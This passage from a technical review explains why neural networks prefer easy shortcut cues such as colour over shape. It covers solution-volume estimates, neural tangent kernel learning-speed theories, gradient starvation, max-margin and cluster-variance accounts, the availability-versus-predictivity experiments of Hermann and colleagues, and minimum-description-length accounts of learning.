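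Such improvements are easy to check because large overestimates are extremely unlikely. The probability that an estimate is too high by at least a factor of 10^m is at most 1 in 10^m. If one preconditioner gives an estimate thousands of orders of magnitude above another's, the higher one is almost certainly closer to the true volume. But Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their best estimates are to the true volume.

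For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate the probability of drawing a network with nearly the same behaviour at about 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^8). The denominator is a 1 followed by 360 million zeros, or nearly 12 zeros for each of the model's 31 million parameters. This estimate covers the neighbourhood of only one good language model, so it doesn't show that good language models in general are this rare. Testing the volume hypothesis also requires comparing this volume with the volume around another solution.

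Scherlis and Belrose made such a comparison with image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They "poisoned" one network by adding a term to its loss that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of images. This network still fitted the ordinary training data but did worse on new images, and its local volume was smaller than that of a normally trained network. The difference in estimated volume appeared even on clean training images, on which the two networks behaved indistinguishably. But the poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training. Its volume fell below the other's at around 30,000 steps, about when their performance on new images began to diverge strongly.

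This result is consistent with the volume hypothesis, but it doesn't test how training leads to one solution rather than another, because the poisoned network was trained for a different goal. Local volume, like flatness, is measured around one solution at a time, so it can't give the total volume of colour or shape solutions.

The local learning coefficient is a related measure from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that deals with models in which many parameter settings are equivalent. It describes how quickly the low-loss region shrinks as the permitted loss falls. If V(c) is the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most c above the minimum, then for small c

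V(c) ∝ c^λ

and the exponent λ is the coefficient. A bowl that curves upwards in all N directions has λ = N/2, and flat directions make it smaller. In the earlier two-weight network, the low-loss region is a strip around a curve of solutions. Reducing c by a factor of 100 makes the strip ten times as thin, so λ is 1/2, whereas a round bowl in two dimensions has λ = 1.

A lower coefficient means that a solution keeps more of its volume as the tolerance tightens, which is why researchers use it to measure complexity. But because the coefficient is only a rate, it doesn't determine which region is larger. A region with volume 0.001c² has a lower coefficient than one with volume c³ but is smaller whenever c is above 0.001. Scherlis and Belrose therefore prefer to measure V(c) itself over a range of tolerances. In Pythia, the volume changed with the tolerance at the rate expected of a basin that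 curves upward in every direction, N/2, though other researchers have found learning coefficients below that limit. Scherlis and Belrose suspect that the difference comes from comparing behaviour instead of loss, or weighting by the initialisation distribution.

### Larger datasets and smaller regions

Fan and colleagues used local volume to study why networks trained on little data don't find the solutions found with more data. Networks trained on 60 MNIST images scored 67.5 percent on new images, and networks trained on all 60,000 scored 97.7 percent. Both kinds of network fit the 60 images, so both solve the smaller problem.

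On the loss landscape of the 60 images, the better networks had much smaller low-loss regions. The same was true across a range of dataset sizes on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Among the solutions compared, training found the one with the largest volume, even though smaller ones did better on new images. Adding data shrank nearly all the regions, but it shrank the large ones that generalised poorly faster, until a solution that had been relatively small became the largest. These results support the idea that training favours large volume, but they also suggest that large volume doesn't guarantee good generalisation.

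The pattern was less consistent on two other tasks, modular arithmetic and separating the arms of a spiral called a swiss roll. With enough data, the solutions that training found sometimes had a smaller local volume than solutions from larger datasets. Fan and colleagues suggest that there may be many such small solutions, with a large total volume. This may be right, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a large local volume supports it and a small one can be explained by similar solutions that have not been counted. In modular arithmetic, the local volume also shrank steadily during long training while accuracy on new examples rose sharply.

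The estimates also have technical weaknesses. Fan and colleagues used 500 random directions per network without a preconditioner like Scherlis and Belrose's, so a single direction can dominate the result. They argue that the differences on images are large enough to hold despite such errors. On the swiss roll and modular arithmetic, however, differences between random seeds were about as large as the differences they were trying to measure.

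Their explanation for the effect of data does not directly apply to the diagonal dataset. More MNIST images rule out solutions that rely on poor rules, but more diagonal images leave the ratio of colour to shape solutions unchanged and can only reduce the share of solutions that follow neither rule. A single off-diagonal image rules out all the colour solutions, all the shape solutions, or both.

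### Measuring the ratio for two cues

None of these experiments measures how much volume colour solutions fill compared with shape solutions. Ordinary test accuracy can't show this ratio, because colour and shape networks do equally well on new diagonal images. The ratio also can't be inferred from how well random solutions generalise, because the rule that generalises best isn't necessarily the simpler cue. A limited search found no study that compares the learning coefficients of shortcut and core solutions.

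Local estimates could provide part of the answer. One could train a colour network and a shape network and measure the volume around each, using images from all nine cells to define each network's behaviour. If only diagonal images were used, the neighbourhood of a colour network might include networks that label a red square by its shape. Even with all nine cells, these estimates would not give the number of neighbourhoods.

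One could estimate the total volumes with a very small network on the nine-cell task. Suppose the training set has three images from each diagonal cell, with the objects in different positions. A classifier that chose among the three labels at random would fit all nine images once in 3^9 = 19,683 tries. At that rate, collecting 100,000 fitting networks would take about two billion draws, each requiring only a few calculations. One would then show every fitting network several images from each of the other six cells and record whether it follows colour, shape or neither.

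If all 729 labellings were equally likely, about 137 of the 100,000 networks would follow the pure colour rule and about 137 the pure shape rule. Suppose instead that 20,000 followed the colour rule and 200 the shape rule. Colour solutions would then have 100 times the volume of shape solutions. If training the same architecture many times with gradient descent produced 10,000 colour networks for every shape network, volume would account for a factor of 100 and training for another factor of 100.

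Peleg and Hein's correction shows that the trained networks need a standard initialisation and enough training, or the comparison will make gradient descent look too much like random sampling. Network width, depth and the number of images should also vary, because each changed the results in at least one earlier experiment. If shape solutions were too rare to appear by chance, the Wang-Landau algorithm could count them. It would track how many off-diagonal images a network labels by colour and how many by shape, instead of test accuracy.

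The most informative variation would change the cues themselves. Replacing red, green and blue with three similar shades of red should make colour solutions less common among random networks. If solution volume causes the preference for colour, networks trained by gradient descent should shift from colour towards shape by about the same factor. If they still learned colour once it had no volume advantage, the cause would have to be something in the training process.

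## Theories based on how fast a cue is learned

If colour solutions did not outnumber shape solutions, learning speed would be the most obvious remaining explanation for the colour preference. A network would ignore shape because it learned colour first and had little error left to correct, regardless of how many shape solutions exist.

Most theories use the neural tangent kernel to calculate how quickly a network learns a given cue.

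### The neural tangent kernel

Let f(x) be a network's output for the input x, and let ∇f(x) be the list of its derivatives with respect to every weight. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) of two inputs is the dot product of their lists:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

K(x, x′) measures how much a training step that raises the output for x′ also raises the output for x. If K is large for two red objects of different shapes, correcting the network's answer for one also largely corrects its answer for the other.

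Suppose the loss is half the squared error, summed over the training examples, and gradient descent takes very small steps at a rate η. Each example changes the weights along its own ∇f, in proportion to its error. The output for any input x therefore changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = η × Σ K(x, xᵢ)(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

where the sum runs over the training examples. If r is the vector of errors yᵢ − f(xᵢ), and K is now the matrix of kernel values for every pair of training examples, this becomes dr/dt = −ηKr.

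An eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors that the matrix only rescales, by a factor λ called the eigenvalue. The error in that pattern shrinks at a rate of ηλ times its current size, so

error at time t = initial error × e^(−ηλt)

Suppose two patterns have eigenvalues of 10 and 1. When the error in the faster one has fallen to 1 percent of its initial value, ηt is about 0.46, and 63 percent of the initial error in the slower one remains. The derivation treats K as constant, which is accurate for extremely wide networks because each weight barely moves during training.

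Patterns that follow large differences between inputs tend to have large eigenvalues. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) measured such differences in Coloured MNIST, where digits are red or green and the colour usually matches the label. Colour accounted for 25.4 percent of the variance in the images, and digit class for 16.6 percent.

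But the decay formula doesn't explain cue choice by itself. With squared error, training eventually removes the error in every pattern that has a positive eigenvalue, so the network should still learn a slow cue, only later. On the diagonal dataset, colour and shape predict the same label for each training example, so the two cues don't have separate patterns and differ only in how much each contributes to the kernel.

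### A linear example

A model with two weights shows why these contributions matter. Its output is f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and every training input is y(3, 1), where the label y is +1 or −1. The shortcut cue is x₁ and the core cue is x₂. Both predict the label perfectly, but the shortcut cue is three times as large.

The squared error is the same for every example, (3w₁ + w₂ − 1)², and its gradient is always a multiple of (3, 1). Weights that start at zero therefore move along the direction (3, 1) until 3w₁ + w₂ = 1, at (0.3, 0.1). For an input with label +1, the shortcut then contributes 0.9 to the output and the core cue 0.1. Without the shortcut, the core cue's weight would have grown to 1. On the conflicting input (3, −1), the output is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the shortcut determines the prediction.

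For this model ∇f(x) is x, so the kernel of two inputs with the same label is 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10. The shortcut contributes nine tenths of the kernel and ends up contributing nine tenths of the output. A cue that is three times as strong contributes nine times as much to the output because its strength both makes its weight grow faster and multiplies that weight.

Real networks start from random weights, and this changes the result. Gradient descent can move the weights only along (3, 1), so whatever the starting weights contained in the perpendicular direction, (1, −3), stays there. If a is the size of that leftover part, the output on (3, −1) is 0.8 + 1.9a. When the starting weights come from a standard Gaussian distribution, so does a, and the output is positive only about 66 percent of the time. Smaller starting weights leave a smaller residue:

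| Standard deviation of starting weights | Share of runs that follow the shortcut |
|---|---|
| 2 | 58% |
| 1 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 95% |
| 0.1 | more than 99.99% |

Instead of training the model, we can draw weights at random from the same Gaussian distribution and keep only those with almost exactly zero loss. This fixes 3w₁ + w₂ at 1 but does not restrict a, which keeps its Gaussian distribution. The sampled models therefore have exactly the same distribution as the trained ones and follow the shortcut equally often. The speed and volume accounts predict the same result here, so agreement between the two procedures would not show which account is right.

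Training and sampling give the same results only if the sampler draws from the distribution used to initialize training. If training starts near zero and the sampler draws from a standard Gaussian, training follows the shortcut almost every time, while sampling follows it 66 percent of the time. Someone who overlooked the difference in scale could mistake the resulting gap for an effect of gradient descent.

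The loss also matters. Guess-and-check sampling, which accepts any weights that label the training inputs correctly, produces models that follow the shortcut about 80 percent of the time at every scale. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, keeps falling as the network becomes more confident, so training continues to push the weights along (3, 1) after the labels are right. By the time 3w₁ + w₂ reaches 5, a model that started from a standard Gaussian follows the shortcut 98 percent of the time, and the figure approaches 100 percent with further training. In this case, training produces a stronger preference for the shortcut than solution volume alone would.

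### Gradient starvation

The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), where it means that frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* generalises the idea to features of different strengths. Its argument relies on the fact that, under cross-entropy, an example's influence on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the example's margin, the output multiplied by the label. This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once a network uses one cue to classify an example correctly and confidently, the example has almost no further influence, even if it also contains a cue that the network hasn't learned.

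In a small experiment, a network with 500 hidden units had to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate them, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After the points were shifted slightly, a straight line could separate them with a gap of only 0.1, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation did not restore the curved boundary.

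The formal theory defines a feature as a direction in weight space along which the training examples jointly push the network. Feature i starves feature j if making i stronger reduces the trained network's response to j. The main theorem is that this happens when two features of unequal strength are coupled, meaning that the same examples contain both. It assumes a fixed kernel, two classes and only two features.

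The linear example has only one feature by this definition, since every training input pushes the weights along (3, 1). The theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply to cues that agree perfectly, although the informal mechanism does. The core cue's weight stops growing at 0.1 because the error has reached zero.

*Gradient Starvation* also proposes a remedy called spectral decoupling, which penalises large outputs instead of large weights. This penalty keeps the network from becoming too confident in the first cue, so examples continue to influence the weights. On Coloured MNIST with the colours mostly reversed at test time, it raised accuracy from 23.7 to 68.4 percent, close to the 73.0 percent of a network that saw only grey images. The network still learned colour, and it did as badly as an ordinary network when the test images contained only colour. But it was less confident on those images,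 and the digit's shape could outweigh the colour when both were present.

This is good evidence that overconfidence in one cue can suppress another, with two reservations. The method's settings were chosen using the test data, and colour predicted the training labels better than shape did. Colour matched the label 80 to 90 percent of the time, while shape could match at most 75 percent because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. The experiment therefore doesn't show which cue a network prefers when both are equally predictive.

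### Large margins and small weights

Max-margin theories describe where training ends up, not the order in which a model learns cues. If a linear model can separate two classes, long training with cross-entropy brings its weights towards the direction of the max-margin solution, which is the smallest-norm weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. A strong cue needs less weight to produce the same margin, so keeping the norm small favours strong cues. In the linear example, the smallest-norm weights with 3w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 are (0.3, 0.1), which gradient descent from zero also reached under squared error.

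Examples in which the cues disagree complicate this explanation. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) considers a core cue that always equals the label and a shortcut that usually matches it. If the training data include all four combinations of cue values, the max-margin solution puts no weight on the shortcut. Any such weight would reduce the margin on examples where the shortcut is wrong, and the core cue would need a larger weight to restore it.

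Max-margin classifiers nevertheless used the shortcut in a more realistic test. Nagarajan and colleagues represented handwritten digits by many random features, which were enough to separate the two classes, and added one number as a "background colour". As they strengthened the link between background and label in training, accuracy fell steadily on test images with the link reversed. They trace such failures to a statistical and a geometric skew in the data. The geometric skew arises because a classifier that relies partly on the shortcut can fit the training set with smaller weights.

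*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can happen even with more examples than weights. Each input had 300 numbers. One was a shortcut of size 10 that matched the label 90 percent of the time, one was a core cue of size 1 that always matched it, and the other 298 were random noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly. On data where the shortcut matched the label only 10 percent of the time, its accuracy was below 40 percent, and 50,000 passes through the training data did not bring it above chance.

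The model used the shortcut for the 900 or so examples where the shortcut gave the right label, and memorised the noise in the rest. Memorisation is easy when there are many noise columns. If the noise weights are a sum of the exceptions' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label, the margins of those exceptions grow in proportion to the number of columns, d, while the disturbance to other examples grows only as √d. Puli and colleagues prove that with few enough exceptions, enough noise columns and a strong enough shortcut, the max-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the core cue.

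They propose aiming for equal margins instead of large ones. In their data, a model with fewer weights than examples must use only the core cue to give every example the same margin. They therefore designed losses that rise again once a margin passes a threshold, and these reduced shortcut learning in several image and language tasks. But the remedy depends on the training data containing exceptions to the shortcut. A diagonal dataset has none, so controlling the margin can't determine which cue the model learns. In the linear example, any weights with 3w₁ + w₂ = 1 give equal margins, including (1/3, 0), which uses only the shortcut.

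### Variation within groups

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that large margins are not the only cause of shortcut learning, even when the training data contains exceptions to the shortcut. They model the data as clusters. Most examples belong to clusters that contain the shortcut, and a few belong to clusters where it is missing or misleading. Cluster k contains a share πₖ of the data, and its examples are scattered around a centre μₖ with variance σₖ². The model they analyse is linear, so its kernel is the dot product of the inputs.

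Their first proposition gives the learning speeds. Let v be the average variance within clusters, weighted by cluster size. When the centres are at right angles to one another, the eigenvalue for cluster k is

λₖ = v + πₖ‖μₖ‖²

A larger cluster has a larger eigenvalue, so the model learns its direction faster. Under squared error this could still be a temporary advantage, but the second proposition shows that it lasts. After training, the weight on the direction of cluster k has the size

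|wₖ| = πₖ‖μₖ‖ / (v + πₖ‖μₖ‖²)

For example, let one cluster hold 90 percent of the data and another 10 percent, with both centres at distance 1 from the origin. With no variance, both weights end up at 1, even though they are learned at different speeds. If the variance v is 0.5, the weights are 0.64 and 0.17. This happens because scattered inputs add errors that grow with the weights, so large weights are worthwhile only in directions that help with many examples. Lim and colleagues found the same pattern in a small ReLU network, whose decision boundary depended on the cluster sizes only when the clusters were widely scattered.

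One stated limitation is that distant centres raise the eigenvalue but lower the weight. This conflict mostly disappears when you look at outputs instead of weights. At the centre of cluster k, the direction contributes |wₖ| × ‖μₖ‖ to the output, which equals πₖ‖μₖ‖² / λₖ and rises with both distance and cluster size.

Lim and colleagues also found that controlling the margin with a penalty on large outputs, as in spectral decoupling, does not remove the preference for larger clusters. Under squared error, the penalty shrinks all the weights equally, so the preference stays the same. Under cross-entropy, an increasingly strong penalty leads to the same ratio of weights as squared error, which still favours the larger clusters.

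This result is compatible with Puli and colleagues' because the two assume different data. Puli and colleagues' core cue contains no noise, so a model can fit every example exactly using that cue alone. In Lim and colleagues' clusters, every direction is noisy, and no linear model fits the data exactly. Photographs of real objects are probably closer to the noisy case.

Lim and colleagues extended the idea to a pretrained ResNet-18 on photographs of birds and celebrities. They found that shortcut labels aligned more closely than the true labels with the eigenvectors of the network's kernel that had the largest eigenvalues. However, they chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the trained network's predictions, which partly selected for labels that matched what it had learned. A test on digits with an added patch avoids this problem. As the patch grew from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels, its label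 aligned more closely with these eigenvectors.

### Linear and ReLU networks

A theorem in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2024) shows that linear networks have no bias towards more available cues, while ReLU networks with one hidden layer do. A cue's availability is how easily a network can extract the cue, regardless of how well the cue predicts the label. The theorem at first seems to contradict the linear example above, in which the model gave 90 percent of its output to the stronger cue.

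The theorem's measure of bias explains this. Availability is a scale factor aᵢ on cue i, and μᵢ sets how well the cue predicts the label. Rescaling one cue gives a modified prediction function, which is compared with the original after each is divided by its overall size, so that only their shapes matter. A network is unbiased if this normalised similarity is equally sensitive to rescaling either cue.

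For the linear example, with scale factors of 3 and 1, the theorem's formula for the linear network gives a function proportional to 0.3x₁ + 0.1x₂, the same solution that gradient descent found. Deleting the shortcut leaves 10 percent of the output, and deleting the core cue leaves 90 percent. The remaining function has the same shape as the original in both cases, so the normalised similarity stays at 1. "Unbiased" therefore means that rescaling a cue does not change the shape of the function, even if the cues contribute unequally to the output.

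In a ReLU network the shape does change. The same calculation gives a similarity of 0.965 after deleting the shortcut, while deleting the core cue changes it by less than one part in a million. The theorem itself considers very small rescalings, for which the two cues differ only from the ninth derivative onwards:

|ζ₁| − |ζ₂| = 5670 (a₁a₂μ₁μ₂)⁸ (a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²) / ‖Aμ‖¹⁸

Here ζᵢ is the sensitivity to cue i, and ‖Aμ‖² = a₁²μ₁² + a₂²μ₂². When the cues are equally predictive, the sign depends only on availability, so the network is always biased towards the more available cue. When they are not, the network can still be biased towards a more available cue that predicts less well, provided its product aμ is larger. The theorem is more useful for the direction of the bias than for its size, since a ninth-order effect is tiny for small changes.

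Linear models can also be unbiased in a more ordinary sense. If two cues vary independently to some extent, the data determine a single best set of weights, and tripling the scale of one cue divides its best weight by three without changing the predictions. In the linear example, the cues are perfectly collinear, so infinitely many solutions fit equally well, and scale affects which one training reaches. The theorem's proof also makes the cues collinear, because it assumes so little variation within each class that the data shrink to two points.

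### When a few examples disagree

The effect of a few counterexamples on learning speed is easy to calculate. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition for the shortcut to have the faster start:

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and core cues in the kernel, and α is the share of examples in which they agree. At the start of training, every example has the same influence. All of them strengthen the core cue, while a share α strengthens the shortcut and a share 1 − α weakens it, for a net effect of 2α − 1. When the condition holds, the expected loss on the disagreeing examples initially rises, even as the loss on the others falls. On a diagonal dataset α is 1, and the condition reduces to β_s > β_c.

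The linear example fits this model, with β_s = 9 and β_c = 1. The shortcut starts faster if it agrees with the core cue in more than 56 percent of examples. But if they agree in 95 percent, only the core cue fits every example, so training with squared error must eventually settle on it. The kernel's two eigenvalues, averaged over the examples, are then about 9.8 and 0.17. Starting from zero weights, the model follows the shortcut on conflicting inputs for about seven times as long as it takes to remove 99 percent of the error component with the larger eigenvalue. Hermann and Lampinen saw a similar sequence in their networks, which learned the easy cue first and later came to rely on the more predictive one.

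As counterexamples become rarer, the smaller eigenvalue approaches zero and the switch takes longer. The diagonal dataset is the limiting case with no counterexamples, so the switch never happens and the cue that is ahead early in training stays ahead.

Fazla and Hashemi's proof assumes a fixed kernel and separate sets of weights for the two cues. It also leaves the strengths β_s and β_c unknown, so the condition explains how strength and agreement trade off but can't predict which cue a network will prefer in new data unless someone measures the strengths.

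Li and colleagues offer a more ambitious theory based on evolutionary games. They treat each training example as a player that promotes either the core cue or the shortcut, and assume that the strategy that reduces the loss more spreads to more examples. Under their assumptions, every example ends up promoting the shortcut if gradient descent uses the whole dataset at each step, and the core cue if it uses small random batches.

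The second prediction is hard to reconcile with the evidence. Shah and colleagues' networks relied completely on the simple cue when trained with SGD, which uses random batches. Li and colleagues note that a strong early lead for the shortcut may be hard to reverse. Their theorems also assume that separate core and shortcut subnetworks already exist, and they tested the theory only on Coloured MNIST. Small batches scored 98.06 percent there on ordinary test images, against 97.10 percent for larger batches, but colour matches the label in most of these images, so the scores are weak evidence about which cue the networks used. Batch size may still matter, as the theory claims, but the theory doesn't explain why networks trained with small batches prefer shortcuts.

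### What fixed kernels leave out

One of the main things neural networks do during training is change their internal representations, which a fixed kernel rules out. Hermann and Lampinen found that the less favoured cue was harder to decode from some layers after training than before. This could not happen in a network whose representations stay almost fixed. Real networks may therefore strengthen an early preference by changing their kernel, or reverse it by developing better detectors for a cue that is learned slowly.

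Linear models also substitute a cue's size for its complexity, so the shortcut in the linear example is easier only because its numbers are larger, not because extracting it takes less computation. The ReLU theorem goes beyond linear models, but it covers only two-layer networks, uses a quadratic approximation to the kernel, and assumes almost no variation within each class. With so little variation, any cue that predicts the label at all predicts it almost perfectly. The formula's account of the trade-off between predictiveness and availability is therefore less secure than its result for equally predictive cues.

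One could still test the speed account directly on the colour preference, using the full DSprites dataset, where the cues vary independently. The test would compute the kernel of an untrained ResNet20 and measure how closely each cue's labels align with the eigenvectors that have the largest eigenvalues. If learning speed in the fixed-kernel sense explains the preference, the ranking from most to least aligned should be colour, scale, shape, orientation. Replacing the colours with three similar reds would not separate this account from the volume account, since it should lower both colour's alignment and its solution volume. The most useful cases would be those where kernel alignment and a direct estimate of solution volume predict preferences for different cues.

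## Experiments that vary predictiveness, availability and data size

A diagonal dataset can show which of two cues a network prefers, but not how strongly. To measure this, researchers make the easier cue less reliable and check whether the network still uses it. They also vary the amount of training data, since a network that relies on a poor cue after a few hundred examples may not do so after a hundred thousand.

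### Two cues with separate settings

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2024) built datasets in which they could change a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) without changing its availability. Each example has a label of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut cue and z_c for the core cue. Each number is drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred at μ for the +1 class and −μ for the −1 class, so the best guess at the label from one number alone is its sign. This guess is right 90 percent of the time when μ = 1.28 and 85 percent when μ = 1.04.

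The network doesn't receive these two numbers directly. Its input is a list of 100 numbers,

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

where w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1. The amplification factors α_s and α_c control availability. Raising α_s makes the shortcut a larger part of the input but no more reliable. Another way to control availability is nesting, which passes a cue through extra layers of a random network that the trained network then has to undo.

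The two numbers carry partly different information, so even the best possible classifier usually needs both. For this reason, Hermann and colleagues compare each network with an optimal classifier instead of expecting it to ignore the shortcut. They test both on 900 points that cover a grid of values of z_s and z_c, and give each a reliance score:

reliance = |average of ŷ × sign(z_s)| − |average of ŷ × sign(z_c)|

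Here ŷ is the predicted label, +1 or −1. A classifier that follows only the shortcut scores 1, and one that follows only the core cue scores −1. A network's shortcut bias is its reliance minus that of the optimal classifier.

A positive bias means that the network relies on the shortcut more than the optimal classifier does, but the core cue may still have more influence than the shortcut. Suppose the core cue is right 90 percent of the time and the shortcut 85 percent. With the correlation between cues that Hermann and colleagues used, the optimal classifier's reliance is about −0.67. A network with a bias of 0.5 would have a reliance of −0.17, so it would still follow the core cue slightly more than the shortcut.

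### Availability against predictivity

Hermann and colleagues trained networks on 3,200 examples at a time, kept the core cue's predictivity at 0.9, and averaged the results of ten runs. Their main network had eight layers of 128 ReLU units. When both cues had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks favoured the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, its greater availability biased the networks towards it even if it was less predictive than the core cue.

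This would barely show in ordinary test accuracy. With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, the optimal classifier is right about 91 percent of the time, and a network that used only the shortcut would be about six percentage points less accurate.

The bias also depended on the network's depth and activation function. Deeper networks were more biased when the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and 64 times the core cue's amplification. ReLU and tanh networks were more biased than linear ones when the cues were equally predictive and the amplification ratio was 32. A single hidden layer of ReLU units was enough to produce a bias, as the kernel theorem in the same paper predicts. Nesting had a similar effect to amplification. Networks favoured a directly accessible shortcut over a core cue behind several random layers, although this result comes from only three runs per setting.

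Kolmogorov complexity alone doesn't easily explain the amplification results, because multiplying a number by 64 hardly changes the length of the program that reads it. The results fit the speed account well, since larger inputs produce larger gradients. They also fit the abundance account, because a network needs large weights to use a faint cue, and random initialisation rarely produces large weights.

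Training time may account for part of the bias. The networks took 5,000 gradient steps by default, and some might have used the faint cue more if training had continued. But training time can't fully explain the difference between linear and nonlinear networks, because Hermann and colleagues gave both the same data and initial weights.

The generator sets predictivity and availability separately, but the two may be linked in a network trained on the data. Lim and colleagues, using their own measure of availability, found that a shortcut label became more available as its correlation with the true label increased. According to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), Lovering and colleagues could predict a cue's influence on a language model from a similar pair of quantities, namely how easily the cue could be extracted after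 pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data gave for it.

### Larger objects and altered backgrounds

Hermann and colleagues next turned the two hidden numbers into pictures. Each picture contained a circle, whose colour depended on the shortcut number, and a square, whose colour depended on the core number. They varied the circle's area from 400 to 2,000 pixels and trained a ResNet-18. When the cues were equally predictive, the bias towards the circle grew with its size. When the circle had four times the square's area, but covered only about 3 percent of the picture, the network was biased towards it even if it was less predictive.

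An earlier experiment pointed to the same effect. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, trained ResNet-18s on pictures that each contained two of ten items: four coloured circles, three shapes and three textured patches. They tested the networks on pairs of items from different classes. Networks preferred items with more pixels, and the preferences reversed when Wolff and Wolff swapped the sizes of the large and small items. After accounting for size, they found no general preference for colour, shape or texture.

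This does not explain the colour preference that Scimeca and colleagues found, because colour, shape, scale and orientation all belonged to the same object in their images, so colour had no advantage in area. Wolff and Wolff also found that when they gradually changed the blue circle's colour towards green, networks relied less on both the blue and the green circle. This supports the suspicion that Scimeca and colleagues' ranking depends partly on their choice of four very distinct colours.

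For a more realistic test, Hermann and colleagues used Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They trained ResNet-18s to tell land birds from water birds, kept the bird's predictivity at 0.99, and varied how often the background matched the bird. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose for birds on matching backgrounds and fell for birds on mismatched ones. Both changes were much larger than an optimal classifier would show. The result was similar when networks predicted the label "attractive" for celebrity photographs, with a smile as the competing cue.

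They then altered the backgrounds in the training images. Networks classified more birds correctly against the wrong background when the training images had larger birds, missing background patches or grey backgrounds. Noise and blurring also reduced reliance on the background. The effects appeared in ResNet-18s trained from scratch and in a pretrained ResNet-50 given only a new final layer.

These changes affect more than availability. A larger bird is easier to recognise, and a background with most of its patches missing may no longer show whether it is land or water. The predictivity setting describes only how often the background category matches the bird, so it would not reflect this loss of information. The experiments are good evidence that the background's appearance matters, but the synthetic data separate availability from predictivity more cleanly.

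### Learning as compression

Hermann and colleagues used a similar amount of data in all their synthetic experiments. Marty and colleagues ask how a network's choice of cue changes as the dataset grows. They base their answer on the minimum description length principle, under which the best model of a dataset is the one that allows the shortest complete description of it.

Suppose Alice and Bob both have a set of images, but only Alice has the labels. She could send Bob every label, or she could send a rule for predicting them, followed by whatever information he needs to correct its predictions. This is a two-part code. A more complex rule takes longer to send but may need fewer corrections. For a rule p and N training examples, the cost to be minimised is

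total cost = L(p) + N × E(p)

where L(p) is the length of the rule in bits. E(p) is the average number of extra bits per label compared with the best possible predictor.

For example, suppose a simple colour rule takes 100 bits to describe and requires 0.2 extra bits per example, while a more accurate shape rule takes 2,000 bits to describe and requires 0.01 extra bits per example.

| Training examples | Total for colour rule | Total for shape rule |
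|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 bits | 2,010 bits |
| 10,000 | 2,100 bits | 2,100 bits |
| 100,000 | 20,100 bits | 3,000 bits |

The shape rule takes 1,900 more bits to describe but needs 0.19 fewer bits per example, so its total description length is shorter after 1,900 / 0.19 = 10,000 examples. The switch would come later if the shape rule were more complex, and earlier if colour were less reliable.

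The compression account is closely connected to solution volume. A code of L bits corresponds to a probability of 2^(−L), so if each rule p has prior probability 2^(−L(p)), the rule with the shortest total code length is also the most probable given the data. If each rule's prior probability were its solution volume, the compression account would predict the same preferred rule as random sampling. But Marty and colleagues estimate L(p) from how a network learns, not from the volume of its solutions.

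### Prequential coding

Alice could send a neural network by listing its weights, but this would be extremely wasteful. Blier and Ollivier (2018) found a much shorter code in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*. They used prequential coding, in which Alice and Bob agree on an architecture and a training procedure, and then each train a copy of the network as the labels arrive:

1. Alice sends the first few labels without help from a trained network.
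2. Both train identical networks on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice encodes the next block of labels using the network's predictions. A label to which the network gave probability q costs log₂(1/q) bits, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing.
4. They retrain on all the labels sent so far and continue.

By the end, Bob has all the labels and can train the final network himself, without Alice sending any weights. Sending the 60,000 MNIST training labels directly takes about 199,000 bits. Blier and Ollivier's prequential code took 4,100 bits, while listing a network's weights at ordinary precision took more than 8.6 million.

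To estimate the length of the network alone, Marty and colleagues subtract the number of bits that the final network would have needed for the same labels:

L(p) ≈ Σ [log₂(1/pᵢ(yᵢ)) − log₂(1/p_N(yᵢ))]

Here pᵢ(yᵢ) is the probability that the network gave to label i before learning it, and p_N(yᵢ) is the probability that the final network gives it. If we plot the loss on new examples against the number of training examples, the sum is the area between the curve and its final level. For example, a network that guesses between two labels for the first 100 examples and is then always right has a description length of 100 bits. If it guesses for 2,000 examples, the length is 2,000 bits. By this measure, a cue is simple if a network can learn it from few examples.

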